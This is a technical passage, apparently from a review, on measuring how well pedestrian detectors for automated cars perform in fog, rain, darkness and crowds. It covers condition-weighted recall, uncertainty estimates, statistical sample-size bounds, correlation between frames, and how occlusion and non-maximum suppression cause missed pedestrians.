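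The same detector has lower overall recall when the conditions are weighted using accident data. According to NHTSA's *Pedestrians*, a fact sheet on US crashes in 2024, 76% of pedestrian deaths happened in the dark. With night weighted at 76%, recall would be 55%.

The right weights depend on the question. For emergency braking, the 55% is more informative because it roughly estimates what share of the people now killed the detector would have found. To predict how often an automated car will miss somebody, the developer needs the share of encounters that happen at night, and the data on this are poor. National Academies' *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025) explains that the US travel survey does not record whether a trip was in daylight or darkness. The analysts used trips starting between 6 pm and 6 am as a rough substitute, although it is still light at 6 pm for much of the year.

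*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) builds the weighted sum into a safety case. It divides a hazardous scenario into conditions that do not overlap, including a "nominal" condition for everything else, and multiplies the rate of dangerous errors in each by how often that condition occurs. The frequencies could come from sources outside the test, such as weather services. Salay and colleagues warn that these frequencies vary with the region and sometimes with the scenario, since rain that makes the road slippery also reduces visibility. The same detector could therefore have a different expected recall in Phoenix than in Bergen, even if its recall in rain is the same in both cities.

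Precision can be reweighted in this way, using each condition's share of the detections as its weight, but average precision can't, because it depends on how the detections from all conditions rank together. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) reports that average precision also tends to fall as a test set grows, and therefore compares clear, rainy and snowy weather using 725 BDD100K images for each. The paper leaves out fog because the validation set had only 13 foggy images.

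### CUBICS and the uncertainty of small samples

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose a method for estimating performance in each condition together with its uncertainty. They trained a large version of the YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K and counted how many people it found in the validation images.

| Condition | People | Found | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
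| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The low recall in fog hardly affects the pooled figure. If the detector had missed all 22 people there, pooled recall would have dropped by 0.02 percentage points. Recall in clear daytime is also slightly below the pooled value, so the detector must have done better in some other conditions. A developer therefore cannot assume that clear daytime is the easiest case. Herd and colleagues do not report the confidence threshold, so the comparison between conditions is more useful than the absolute recall values.

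The last two columns come from subjective logic, a way of calculating with probabilities that keeps track of how much evidence supports them. Each claim has a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty, which add up to 1:

belief = hits / (people + 2)

disbelief = misses / (people + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (people + 2)

expected recall = belief + prior × uncertainty

The prior is the recall the developer would assume without data, here 0.5. For the 22 people in fog, belief is 5/24, or 0.208, and uncertainty is 2/24, or 0.083. The expected recall is therefore 0.25, compared with the measured 0.23. A pessimistic prior of 0.1 would lower the expected recall to 0.22 and an optimistic one of 0.9 would raise it to 0.28, while the result for clear daytime would hardly change. The rule matters most in tiny samples. For example, the test data contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed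 it. Plain counting gives a recall of zero, whereas CUBICS gives 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, which indicates that more data is needed.

Given these numbers, the true recall in fog has a 95% probability of lying between about 0.10 and 0.44. In rain at night the range is 0.53 to 0.63, which is clearly below clear daytime. Both ranges are valid only if every person is separate evidence, and in fog this is almost certainly false. Becker and colleagues list only one validation image in fog at dawn or dusk, so all 22 people apparently appear in the same picture, and one picture cannot show how a detector performs in fog. The two papers do not fully agree, though, because Herd and colleagues count almost twice as many people as Becker and colleagues' figures suggest for the validation set.

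CUBICS also combines the conditions into one overall figure, weighting each by how often it occurs. The result for people is again 0.653, because the weights come from the same test set. The uncertainty is 21 times that of the plain pooled figure, about what it would be if the pooled figure were based on 1,150 people instead of 24,650. This larger uncertainty reflects the evidence more accurately, but weights based on how often the conditions occur on the road are still needed.

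### Mislabelled conditions

Scores for separate conditions are reliable only if the condition labels are accurate. *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) shows BDD100K images that annotators had tagged as rainy although the weather was clear or cloudy. The weather is undefined for another 1,157 of the dataset's 10,000 validation images.

When the condition is uncertain, CUBICS divides the evidence by probability. If a miss had an 80% chance of occurring in rain and a 20% chance of occurring in dry weather, it counts as 0.8 of a miss for rain and 0.2 for dry weather. This works if the probabilities are right. To test the effect of wrong ones, Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the evidence from clear daytime to snowy nights or to fog at dawn or dusk. Recall on snowy nights rose moderately because there was already plenty of data for them, but recall in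 fog was far more sensitive. By the formulas above, moving 1% of the clear daytime evidence, or about 42 people, would raise recall in fog from 0.25 to 0.51.

Under Herd and colleagues' own formula, mislabelling can make results for rare conditions overconfident, although they conclude that it does not do this and mainly blurs the differences between conditions. The 42 wrongly labelled people would also reduce the uncertainty in fog from 0.083 to 0.030, making the result both too favourable and too certain. A developer should therefore check the labels of rare conditions by hand, which takes little work because there are so few images.

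Better labelling from the start also helps. For *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026), three annotators labelled each of about 504,000 images for 12 attributes, including weather intensity, ground condition and water on the windscreen. If all three disagreed on an attribute, the team marked it as unknown or left it out.

### Testing a threshold in another condition

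ISO/PAS 8800 requires a supplier to report where its detector falls short. To do this, the supplier needs a rule for deciding whether a target met in one condition is also met in another. Patel and Jung (2026) offer such a rule in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. They note that an example statistical argument in ISO 21448 assumes a single environment and does not address other environments.

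Their study concerns cars in lidar data, and it limits false detections, not misses. The detector consists of four separately trained networks of the same type and reports a car if at least three of them find it. One measure of uncertainty is how much their boxes disagree, and another is how low their confidence is. The system rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the planner. The target is to keep the share of accepted detections that are wrong, averaged over frames, at or below α.

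The developer first picks a condition, such as clear weather, and sets aside some of its frames for choosing the threshold. The developer starts with the strictest candidate and relaxes the threshold step by step as long as the data show, with 95% confidence, that the share of wrong detections is no more than α. The developer chooses the last threshold that passes, applies it unchanged to separate frames from another condition, such as rain, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. The interval leads to one of three verdicts.

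| Verdict | Interval for the share of wrong detections | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Entirely at or below α | Use the threshold, if enough real cars still reach the planner |
| Not applicable | Entirely above α | Choose a new threshold, restrict the function or add a later safeguard |
| Not determined | Extends from below α to above it | Record more data and treat the condition as unverified |

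If even the strictest candidate threshold fails in the first condition, there is no threshold to transfer. If the data are independent, the probability of giving a wrong definite verdict is at most 2.5% for each of the two kinds.

Testing in every condition also removes much of the problem of how to weight the conditions. A weighted mean cannot exceed its largest component, so a detector that stays within the limit in each condition also stays within it for any mix of them. Patel and Jung point out that this works for weather, where each frame belongs to one condition, but not for distance, because the same frame can show near and far cars.

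### Results for distance and rain

Patel and Jung tested their method on KITTI and nuScenes. They fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, along with exploratory limits of 5% and 10%, and repeated each test with five random divisions of the frames. They treated every frame as independent in these tests, which overstates the evidence.

At the 1% limit, a threshold chosen for near cars on KITTI was not applicable to far cars in one of five divisions, and a threshold chosen for far cars on nuScenes was not applicable to near cars in three of five. No threshold was judged not applicable after a change of weather at this limit. At the 10% limit, thresholds chosen in the easier condition were more likely to fail. Those moved from near to far cars or from clear weather to rain were not applicable in at least four of five divisions for at least one of the two uncertainty measures, while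 those moved in the opposite directions were always applicable.

Even the thresholds that counted as "applicable" at 1% let through at most 29% of the correct detections, so the planner would not have received most of the cars the detector had found. Frames with no accepted detections count as error-free, so a system could meet the limit by rejecting everything. Most of the loss occurred because the detector was too weak for a 1% limit, not because the condition changed. Thresholds chosen in the same condition typically kept no more than 33% of the correct detections. Patel and Jung therefore ask for a second target, a minimum share of labelled objects that reach the planner. For pedestrians, this target would be more important than the error limit, because every pedestrian the system wrongly rejects becomes a miss.

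Developers often judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the area under a curve that plots wrong detections rejected against correct detections lost. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives examples where a threshold chosen at the 10% limit turned out not to apply.

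| Change of condition | AUROC | Share of all detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |

The AUROC fell with distance. It rose slightly in rain, although the threshold no longer met its limit. The AUROC compares wrong detections with correct ones but does not depend on how many of each there are. Suppose that the threshold accepts half of the correct detections and 14% of the wrong ones in both kinds of weather. Out of 100 detections in clear weather, it accepts about 34 correct and 5 wrong ones, so 12% of the accepted detections are wrong. Out of 100 detections in rain, more are wrong, and it accepts about 29 correct and 6 wrong ones, so 17% are wrong. Patel and Jung measured the same percentages, so the larger number of wrong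 detections is enough to explain the rise from 12% to 17%.

The average over frames rose even more, from 9% to 17%, because in rain more of the wrong detections were in frames with few accepted detections. A frame whose only accepted detection is wrong counts as 100% wrong, while a frame with one wrong detection among ten counts as 10% wrong. Rain may not account for the whole increase. The nuScenes recordings in rain also differ from the others in place and traffic, there are only 24 of them, and the label "rain" may include wet roads after a shower.

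### How much data a limit requires

To show that a failure rate is below 1%, it is not enough to observe no failures in a few tests. Salay and colleagues suggest calculating an upper limit for the error rate as

upper limit = m + z × √(m × (1 − m) / N)

where m is the measured rate, N the number of frames and z is 2.58 for 99% confidence. With no errors, m is 0 and so is the upper limit, however small N is. The formula would therefore "prove" perfection from 31 frames.

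A different calculation is necessary for this case. If the true failure rate is α, the probability of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a detector with a failure rate of α or more must have at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests by luck:

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

For small α, ln(1 − α) is close to −α, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n must be at least about 3/α. A 1% limit requires 299 tests without a failure, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. Patel and Jung need 299 tests to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it in a new condition, because they allow only a 2.5% chance of error in the second step. These minimums apply only if no test fails. With one failure, a 1% limit requires 473 tests.

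*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) applies the same calculation to whole vehicles. In 2019 there was one death per 250 million kilometres on German roads. An automated car would have to drive about 750 million kilometres without a death to show that it is no worse. Under further assumptions, such as that an automated car should be at least ten times safer, the paper estimates that labelling the images for such a test would cost over €1 trillion. It concludes that direct proof is largely infeasible. This is a good reason to test the detector against its own, less extreme limits. In the invented example of the pedestrian between parked cars, the car is allowed to fail in at most 0.2% of encounters. Showing that it meets this limit takes 1,497 encounters without a failure, and as many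 again for each further condition.

Showing that a detector does not meet its limit can take far fewer recordings. If its true failure rate in fog were 1%, the probability of three or more failures in 13 independent foggy recordings would be about 0.03%, so three failures would be strong evidence that the rate is higher. A small test set can therefore be enough to reject a detector that is poor in fog, even though it is too small to show that a good one meets the limit.

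### Why frames do not count separately

The bound applies to independent tests, but results from consecutive frames are not independent. A hundred consecutive frames in which the detector finds the same pedestrian are therefore closer to one success than to a hundred. The strength of the dependence between frames varies with the cause of the error. Salay and colleagues suggest that errors due to rain or snow in the air may be independent from frame to frame, while errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car persist.

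The 6,019 labelled frames in the validation part of nuScenes come from only 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each. If each recording counts once, there are too few even to choose a threshold for a 1% limit, which takes 299. With no failures, 150 recordings can only show that the failure rate is below 2%, and the 24 recordings in rain can only show that it is below about 12%. Patel and Jung also had to divide the recordings between choosing and testing the threshold, which left 9 to 12 in rain for each purpose.

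Counting recordings instead of frames reduced the number of definite verdicts from 168 to 5 out of 240. All five were "applicable" at the 10% limit. By this stricter count, the study shows that two of the best-known driving data sets are too small to establish whether any threshold fails in rain or at a distance.

Counting each recording once may be too strict, since a car can pass several unrelated pedestrians in 20 seconds. A common approximation for the number of independent frames is

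effective number = frames / (1 + (frames per recording − 1) × correlation)

With 40 frames per recording and a correlation of 0.1 between the errors in any two of them, the 6,019 frames would count as about 1,200 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they would count as about 290, just below the minimum. Patel and Jung plan to measure the correlation but have not done so yet. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that little of it remains once a car has driven ten metres, which would make most frames from a moving car nearly independent. This is a guess, and it seems too optimistic for darkness or rain, which usually last for the whole recording. Until the correlation has been measured for a given detector, it is safer to count recordings instead of frames. Even that can overstate the number of independent samples, because several nuScenes recordings come from the same drive.

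Other researchers handle the problem by resampling. For nuScenes, *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) draws 150 recordings at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the score from all their frames. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) goes further by resampling whole drives. In *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of video prediction unrelated to driving, drawing whole videos instead of single trials made the intervals up to 2.12 times as wide, as would be expected with less than a quarter as many independent trials. Resampling does not help if there were no failures, because every resample will also have none.

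Developers must also put all frames from one recording in the same set when they divide their data. ISO/PAS 8800 lists nearly identical frames in training and test data as a lack of independence.

### How finely to divide the conditions

A coarse division can mix easy and hard cases. "Night" includes well-lit shopping streets as well as country roads. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that misses may cluster in cases their conditions do not separate, such as pedestrians in dark clothing at night. But each further distinction multiplies the number of combinations. Six kinds of weather and three times of day give 18, and adding four levels of crowding would give 72.

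When the validation images in BDD100K are split by weather and time of day, only seven of the 18 combinations have at least 299 images. Rain at night has 286. Each image comes from a different video, so the number of images is close to the number of independent recordings, but many images contain no pedestrian. Becker and colleagues found only 55 people in the 279 images of residential streets at night.

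Testing more conditions also raises the chance that the detector passes at least one by luck. Patel and Jung advise dividing the permitted error probability by the number of verdicts the safety argument relies on. With 18 conditions and a total error probability of 5%, each condition requires 586 recordings without a failure instead of 299. The increase is moderate, and the main obstacle is still finding that many recordings of fog.

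Developers can save data by merging conditions in which the detector behaves alike. Becker and colleagues compared how a small detector's recall, precision and false alarms for vehicles changed with the confidence threshold across conditions. On their scale, overcast, rainy and snowy days differed from clear days by 0.41 to 0.50, about as much as two samples of the same condition differed (up to 0.44). Clear, rainy and snowy nights differed from clear days by 1.77 to 2.36. For this detector, a developer could therefore merge the daytime weather conditions but not day and night. Road type also mattered, with a difference of 1.14 between city streets and motorways by day.

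However, for vehicles that appeared large in the image, and so were probably close, results in daytime rain and snow did differ from those in clear weather by more than chance. The comparison did not cover pedestrians. A difference can also go unnoticed when there is too little data. When Adee and colleagues added the distinction between city and motorway to their lidar model, the number of badly explained scenes fell by only 4%, and the experts called the result inconclusive because so little of the data came from cities. Developers should decide how to divide the conditions before they see the results, or they could merge a failing condition with an easier one so that the failure no longer shows.

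### Conditions that occur together

Developers would need much less data if they could test darkness and rain separately and calculate the result for rain at night. For that calculation, they would have to know how often the two conditions coincide and how they affect the detector together.

This requires the frequencies of combinations of conditions, not only of each condition separately. National Academies data show that 84% of US pedestrian deaths in rain happened in darkness, compared with 73% of those in clear weather. In its general form, CUBICS multiplies separate estimates for weather and light, which assumes that the two are independent. In the BDD100K validation set, 53% of images have clear weather and 39% show night, so 21% would show a clear night if weather and light were independent. The actual share is 33%, partly because the annotators hardly ever labelled a night sky as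 cloudy. Counting the combinations directly avoids this error.

A detector's performance can be harder to predict under combined conditions than under a single one. Becker and colleagues trained a network to estimate, from a single image, how a pedestrian detector's recall and false alarms depend on its threshold. They added up to two of 15 artificial disturbances, such as blur or fog, to each photograph. The average error of the estimate was 0.045 for a single disturbance at a new strength, 0.077 for pairs of disturbances the network had seen together in training, and 0.081 for pairs it had not. These results are a reason to test important combinations directly, although they don't prove that real rain and darkness interact.

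### Collected and simulated data

Waiting for rare conditions to turn up is impractical. Fog appears in 143 of the nearly 80,000 labelled BDD100K images, so a project that recorded at random in the same way would need about 167,000 videos to obtain 299 in fog. Going out when the forecast predicts fog takes far less recording. Researchers did something similar for ACDC, a data set made for testing in bad conditions. According to *SUSTechGAN* (2024), it has about 1,000 images each for fog, night, rain and snow.

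When developers deliberately collect images in difficult conditions, pooled performance is useless as an estimate of performance on the road, because a quarter of the images may show fog that hardly ever occurs there. Developers can avoid this problem by scoring each condition separately and weighting the scores by how often each condition occurs, estimated from other data. A greater risk is that the recordings are too similar. Three hundred recordings from one foggy morning in one town share the same fog and streets, and perhaps some of the same pedestrians. They could show how the detector performs on that morning, but not in fog in general. The recordings need to come from many days and places, which again takes time.

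Simulated weather is quicker to produce. *Adversarial Defense Teacher for Cross-Domain Object Detection under Poor Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes Foggy Cityscapes, which adds artificial fog to photographs of city streets taken in normal weather, with visibility of 600, 300 or 150 metres. Since the people and the street stay the same, any additional misses must be due to the fog. But applying three levels of fog to the 500 validation images produces 1,500 images of the same 500 scenes, so the number of independent tests doesn't triple.

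Artificial fog also leaves out much of what happens in real fog, such as droplets on the windscreen or the glare of the car's own headlights. Image generators can change more of the picture. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) uses one to create bad weather in driving images. However, the labels remain valid for testing only if the generator leaves every pedestrian in place and recognisable.

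No number of simulated images can replace the 299 real recordings, because the calculation accounts for chance but not for the difference between simulated and real fog. Simulation is more useful for deciding where to record. If recall falls sharply once simulated visibility drops below 300 metres, the developer knows which kind of fog to look for. The developer can then use a smaller set of real recordings to check whether the detector misses the same kinds of people in real fog as in simulation.

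## Crowded scenes

Crowds are far easier to record than fog, and researchers have published large test sets of crowded scenes. *Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes* (Zhao, Wan and Chan, 2025) reports an average of 23 people per image in CrowdHuman, a widely used set, and between six and seven in CityPersons, which shows ordinary city streets.

A car can miss a pedestrian in a crowd for three reasons: other people hide part of the person, an object such as a parked car does, or the detector finds the person but a later step deletes their bounding box because it overlaps a neighbour's. The first two, called occlusion, remove information from the image that no later step can restore. Developers can fix the third in software, using the same camera and the same image.

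### Hidden by people or by objects

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* uses pixel-level labels to work out what hides each person. Of the 2,549 people it sorts in the CityPersons validation images, 1,617 are clearly visible. Other people hide 438, only slightly more than the 364 hidden by objects or the edge of the image, and another 130 are hidden by both.

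*Repulsion Loss* (2017) found that nearly 60% of the occluded people its detector missed were overlapping another person, and concluded that crowds are the main obstacle. But 59% of all the occluded people in the test (479 of 810) overlapped another person, so the detector missed people in crowds at about the same rate as people behind objects. The test left out anyone less than 65% visible, so the two rates may still differ for heavily hidden people.

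Detection also depends on which part of the body is hidden. For ALFNet, one of the eight detectors Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested, the miss rate at a confidence threshold of 0.25 was 28.7 percentage points higher for people with a hidden left ankle, but only 4.5 points higher for those with a hidden left eye. For Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight, the differences were 6.4 and 2.1 points. Parked cars typically hide the legs, so detectors may be more likely to miss people stepping out between them. However, the comparison does not record what hid the joint, and a hidden eye may just mean that the person was facing away.

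### How suppression deletes a real person

Most detectors produce several boxes for each person because, during training, many candidate positions in the image learn to predict the same person and nothing penalises the repetition, as Huang, Ma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dense Object Detection Based on De-homogenized Queries*. Non-maximum suppression then removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box whose overlap with it exceeds a fixed limit, and repeats with the highest-confidence box that remains.

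In an invented example, a man stands partly behind a woman. All boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 high. Box B is 8 pixels left of box A, and box C is 10 pixels right of box A.

| Box | Person | Confidence | Overlap with box A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Woman | 0.95 | – |
| B | Woman (duplicate) | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| C | Man | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With a limit of 0.5, suppression keeps A and deletes both B and C, so the car misses a man the detector had found. A limit of 0.65 deletes only the duplicate, and a limit of 0.7 keeps all three boxes. If the man stood only 5 pixels to the right of the woman, his box would overlap hers by 0.78, more than the duplicate does, so no limit could delete the duplicate and keep him.

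Even a perfect detector would lose people this way. According to *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?* (2020), applying suppression to the ground-truth boxes of CrowdHuman leaves 95.0% of the people. The loss should be smaller on ordinary streets, since Zhao and colleagues count 2.4 strong overlaps per image in CrowdHuman and 0.32 in CityPersons.

Developers who care mainly about safety have a reason to set a high limit. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* argues that several boxes on the same pedestrian disturb an automated car less than "ghost" detections where nobody is standing. This is convincing for braking, because a car that has to stop for a pedestrian loses nothing if the detector reports that person twice. But benchmarks count the duplicate as a false alarm, so the limit with the best score may be lower than the safest one. Duplicates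 are not entirely harmless, though, because a tracker could turn one into a second person with a separate path.

Overlapping people also make the scoring ambiguous. Suppose the detector reports a single box, 6 pixels to the right of the woman's labelled box. This box overlaps her label by 0.74 and the man's by 0.82, so the usual rule counts the man as found and the woman, who is in full view, as missed. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* avoids this by counting a clearly visible person as found even if the box fits a hidden neighbour better.

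### Softer suppression and detectors that output a set

A softer version of the rule lowers the confidence of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. If it multiplies each confidence by one minus the overlap, the man's box drops from 0.70 to 0.28. The duplicate also drops to 0.28, so no confidence threshold can separate them.

Zhao and colleagues adapt the limit to the crowd. Their detector also predicts how densely people stand in each part of the image, on a scale from 0 to 1 within that image:

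overlap limit = 0.5 + 0.3 × density

At a density of 0.5 the limit is 0.65, which gives the right result for the man and woman. In the densest part of the image the limit is 0.8, and the duplicate remains.

Other designs change what the detector predicts. In *NMS by Representative Region* (2020), the detector outputs one box for each person's whole body and another for the visible part, and suppression compares only the visible parts. The man's visible strip does not overlap the woman's box, so suppression keeps him and removes the duplicate, provided the detector has correctly identified his visible part. CrowdDet (2020) lets one candidate position predict several people, whose boxes cannot delete each other. *NMS-Loss* (Luo, Fang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the ordinary rule but penalises the detector in training whenever suppression deletes a real person or leaves a duplicate.

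Detectors of the DETR family output a set of objects directly, without the final suppression step. They use a fixed number of queries, often 500 or 1,000, each of which reports one box or nothing. In training, an algorithm pairs every labelled person with exactly one query and penalises any other query that reports the same person, so the network learns to avoid duplicates.

This is harder in a crowd, where neighbouring queries draw on almost the same part of the image. Huang and colleagues show the problem with two identical queries, which must both report the same confidence, p. One is paired with the person and should have a high confidence, while the other should have a low one. Their combined loss is

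loss = −ln p − ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.5, so training leaves both queries at that confidence. A confidence threshold below 0.5 then keeps a duplicate detection, and a threshold above 0.5 misses the person. Huang and colleagues therefore give each query a learned code that depends on how it differs from more confident neighbours. On CrowdHuman, this reduced the log-average miss rate, which summarises misses at 0.01 to 1 false alarms per image, from 43.2% to 40.2%. Further changes reduced it to 39.2%.

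Avoiding suppression lowers the miss rate only slightly when few false alarms are allowed. *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?* tested a version of the detector FCOS that outputs a set. Counting even boxes with very low confidence, the detector found 97.6% of the people in CrowdHuman without suppression and 92.3% with it. But its log-average miss rate, which allows few false alarms, was 48.2% without suppression and 49.0% with it. At the thresholds used for this score, the detector had evidently given most of the missed people too little confidence, and suppression had deleted only a few. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest the same. Better training reduced the miss rate of FCOS from 54.0% to 44.5%, and the adaptive limit then reduced it only to 44.1%.

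### Crowd benchmarks

*CrowdQuery* (Dähling, Krebs and Zöllner, 2025) adds a predicted crowd-density map to detectors that output a set of detections, so that the queries receive information about where people stand close together. The table compares its best version with earlier detectors on CrowdHuman.

| Detector | Average precision | Log-average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (2017) | 85.3% | 55.1% |
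| DETR (2020) | 75.9% | 73.2% |
| CrowdDet (2020) | 90.7% | 41.4% |
| Iter-Def-DETR (2022) | 92.1% | 41.5% |
| DDQ (2023) | 93.8% | 39.7% |
| CrowdQuery (2025) | 94.0% | 39.0% |

The original DETR performed poorly in crowds, and its successors took years to outperform detectors that use suppression. DDQ reintroduces suppression inside the network to remove queries that are too similar, and the CrowdQuery version in the table builds on DDQ. Since 2020 the miss rate has fallen by only 2.4 percentage points, and Dähling and colleagues observe that results on CrowdHuman are converging. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (October 2026) still listed RC-DETR's 38.9% as the state of the art.

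These figures are weak evidence of a car's absolute miss rate. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022) points out that CrowdHuman's images come from the web, not from cars. The comparison also doesn't separate lightly hidden people from heavily hidden ones.

Small detectors, which suit the limited computers in a car, miss many people. *DensePed-Lite* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares models with a few million parameters. Its model found 71.3% of the people in CrowdHuman and 52.9% in CityPersons, compared with 67.8% and 51.3% for YOLOv11n, the model it was based on. Precision also rose, so the gain did not come from simply lowering the confidence threshold. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to detecting more occluded people, but this is only a plausible guess because they do not report results by degree of occlusion.

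Scores on the same data set can differ widely. On CityPersons, Wang and colleagues report an average precision of 62.1%, and Zhao and colleagues report 96.7%. Zhao and colleagues enlarged the images and used the benchmark's "reasonable" subset, which leaves out people who appear small in the image or are less than 65% visible. Wang and colleagues reduced their images to 640 × 640 pixels and mention no such exclusion. A supplier that quotes a score like the higher one may have left out the people who are hardest to detect.

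### The gap between lightly and heavily hidden people

Detectors miss slightly more pedestrians under light occlusion and far more under heavy occlusion. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* lists results for the detector BGCNet on CityPersons, where the log-average miss rate is 6.1% for people at least 90% visible, 8.0% for those 65–90% visible and 43.9% for those less than 65% visible. Newer detectors and other data sets show the same kind of gap.

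| Data and detector | Measure | Visible or lightly hidden | Heavily hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons, CSP (2019) | Log-average miss rate | 11.0% | 49.3% |
| CityPersons, F2DNet (2022) | Log-average miss rate | 8.7% | 32.6% |
| STCrowd, CrowdQuery (2025) | Share missed or misplaced | 26% | 42% |
| KITTI, YOLOv8x (tested in 2026) | Share missed | 3% | 27% |

The rows are not comparable. The CityPersons figures divide people at 65% visibility. On STCrowd, a set of crowded scenes with 3D labels, the left-hand figure covers only fully visible people and the right-hand figure covers those more than half hidden. A person in STCrowd also counts as missed if the detector misplaces them by more than a set distance, between 25 centimetres and a metre. The KITTI figures come from *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026), and the one for heavily hidden people is based on at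 most about 130 people.

The 2025 and 2026 CityPersons results of Zhao and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues include no separate figure for heavily occluded people. In *Imagine the Unseen*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) list 34.9% for the detector VLPD on heavily occluded people, against 9.4% on the reasonable subset, which is no better than F2DNet. They warn that papers define heavy occlusion differently, so small differences between their figures mean little. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022) proposes a finer test that covers occlusion from 0% to 99%.

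### Which misses recent gains removed

Between 2019 and 2022, detectors tested on CityPersons improved most on heavily occluded pedestrians. From CSP to F2DNet, the miss rate fell by a third for these pedestrians and by a fifth for the others, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 38 to 24 percentage points.

CrowdQuery's gains on STCrowd were more even. Compared with the detector it extends, it found 3.2 percentage points more of the fully visible people, 3.4 more of the partly hidden and 3.6 more of the heavily hidden. The gap between fully visible and heavily hidden people shrank only from 17.2 to 16.8 points. A detector's overall score in crowds can therefore rise largely because it finds more of the people in full view.

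Zhang and colleagues developed a method for detecting partly hidden pedestrians. It compares each candidate with a typical fully visible pedestrian to locate the hidden parts, then fills in the network's internal features for those parts and scores the candidate again. This improved results for heavily hidden people on CityPersons by up to about seven points. The method can raise the detector's confidence in a partly hidden person, but only if there is already a candidate box for that person.

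None of these results shows whether the detectors now find more people behind other people or more behind objects. The categories in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* could be used to measure this, but the paper reports miss rates only for clearly visible people and leaves detectors designed for occlusion to future work.

Gains on one data set also may not carry over to another. When Onyenweaku and colleagues masked parts of pedestrians in the training images, average precision on KITTI's hardest cases rose by 4.1 percentage points, but results on CityPersons did not improve. DDQ outperforms CrowdDet on CrowdHuman, but CrowdDet has the lower log-average miss rate on STCrowd (30.7% versus 38.5%), so a buyer who looks at only one benchmark could choose the wrong detector.

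A detector can lose much more accuracy when it is used on unfamiliar streets without retraining. Onyenweaku and colleagues labelled 350 images from Lagos, where a detector trained on KITTI had an average precision of 45%, compared with 88% on KITTI itself. The same type of detector trained on CityPersons reached 74% on the Lagos images. *CityPersons* (2017), the paper that introduced the data set, had already reported that training on it transferred better than training on KITTI. The data sets differ in many ways, so crowding may explain only part of these gaps, but a carmaker cannot assume that a good result in German crowds will hold in Nigerian ones.

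### When a miss in a crowd is hazardous

If five people are crossing the road together and the detector misses the one in the middle, the car will normally stop for the other four, so the miss harms nobody. A miss becomes dangerous when the car's reaction to the people it has detected does not protect the person it has missed. For example, the missed person may walk more slowly than the others and still be in the lane when the car moves off again.

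The most serious case is a child who steps out from behind a group on the pavement. The car need not stop for people standing still beside the road, so detecting the group protects the child only if the planner slows down near groups as a precaution.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the child appears when the car is 10 metres away and travelling at 30 km/h, and then walks into its path at 5 km/h. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 9.1 metres to stop, so it stops just in time if the detector finds the child immediately. If the detector finds the child only once 65% of a silhouette half a metre wide is visible, detection is delayed by about 0.23 seconds and the car hits the child at about 14 km/h. Here the poor results for heavily hidden people lead directly to harm, although the child is partly hidden in only two or three images.

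No study seems to have measured how often misses within or behind a group endanger someone. The measures of Lyssenko and colleagues and of Ceccarelli and Montecchi come closest, but they rate each person separately, so a missed person in the middle of a crossing group counts as fully critical even if the car is already braking for the neighbours. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* can instead underrate the danger, because it treats only clearly visible people within about 22 metres as safety-critical. This excludes a child still half hidden behind a group. While the child is completely hidden, annotators cannot see them either, so an ordinary data set has no label to count as a miss.

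Onyenweaku and colleagues offer a signal that could make a planner more cautious. They compare two estimates of a pedestrian's distance, one based on the height of the detection box and the other on the nearest surface inside it. In one image, the estimates are 20.8 metres from the height and 13.6 metres from the nearest surface, because something is standing in front of the person. The signal distinguishes heavily hidden from visible people well, but it works only for people the detector has already found.

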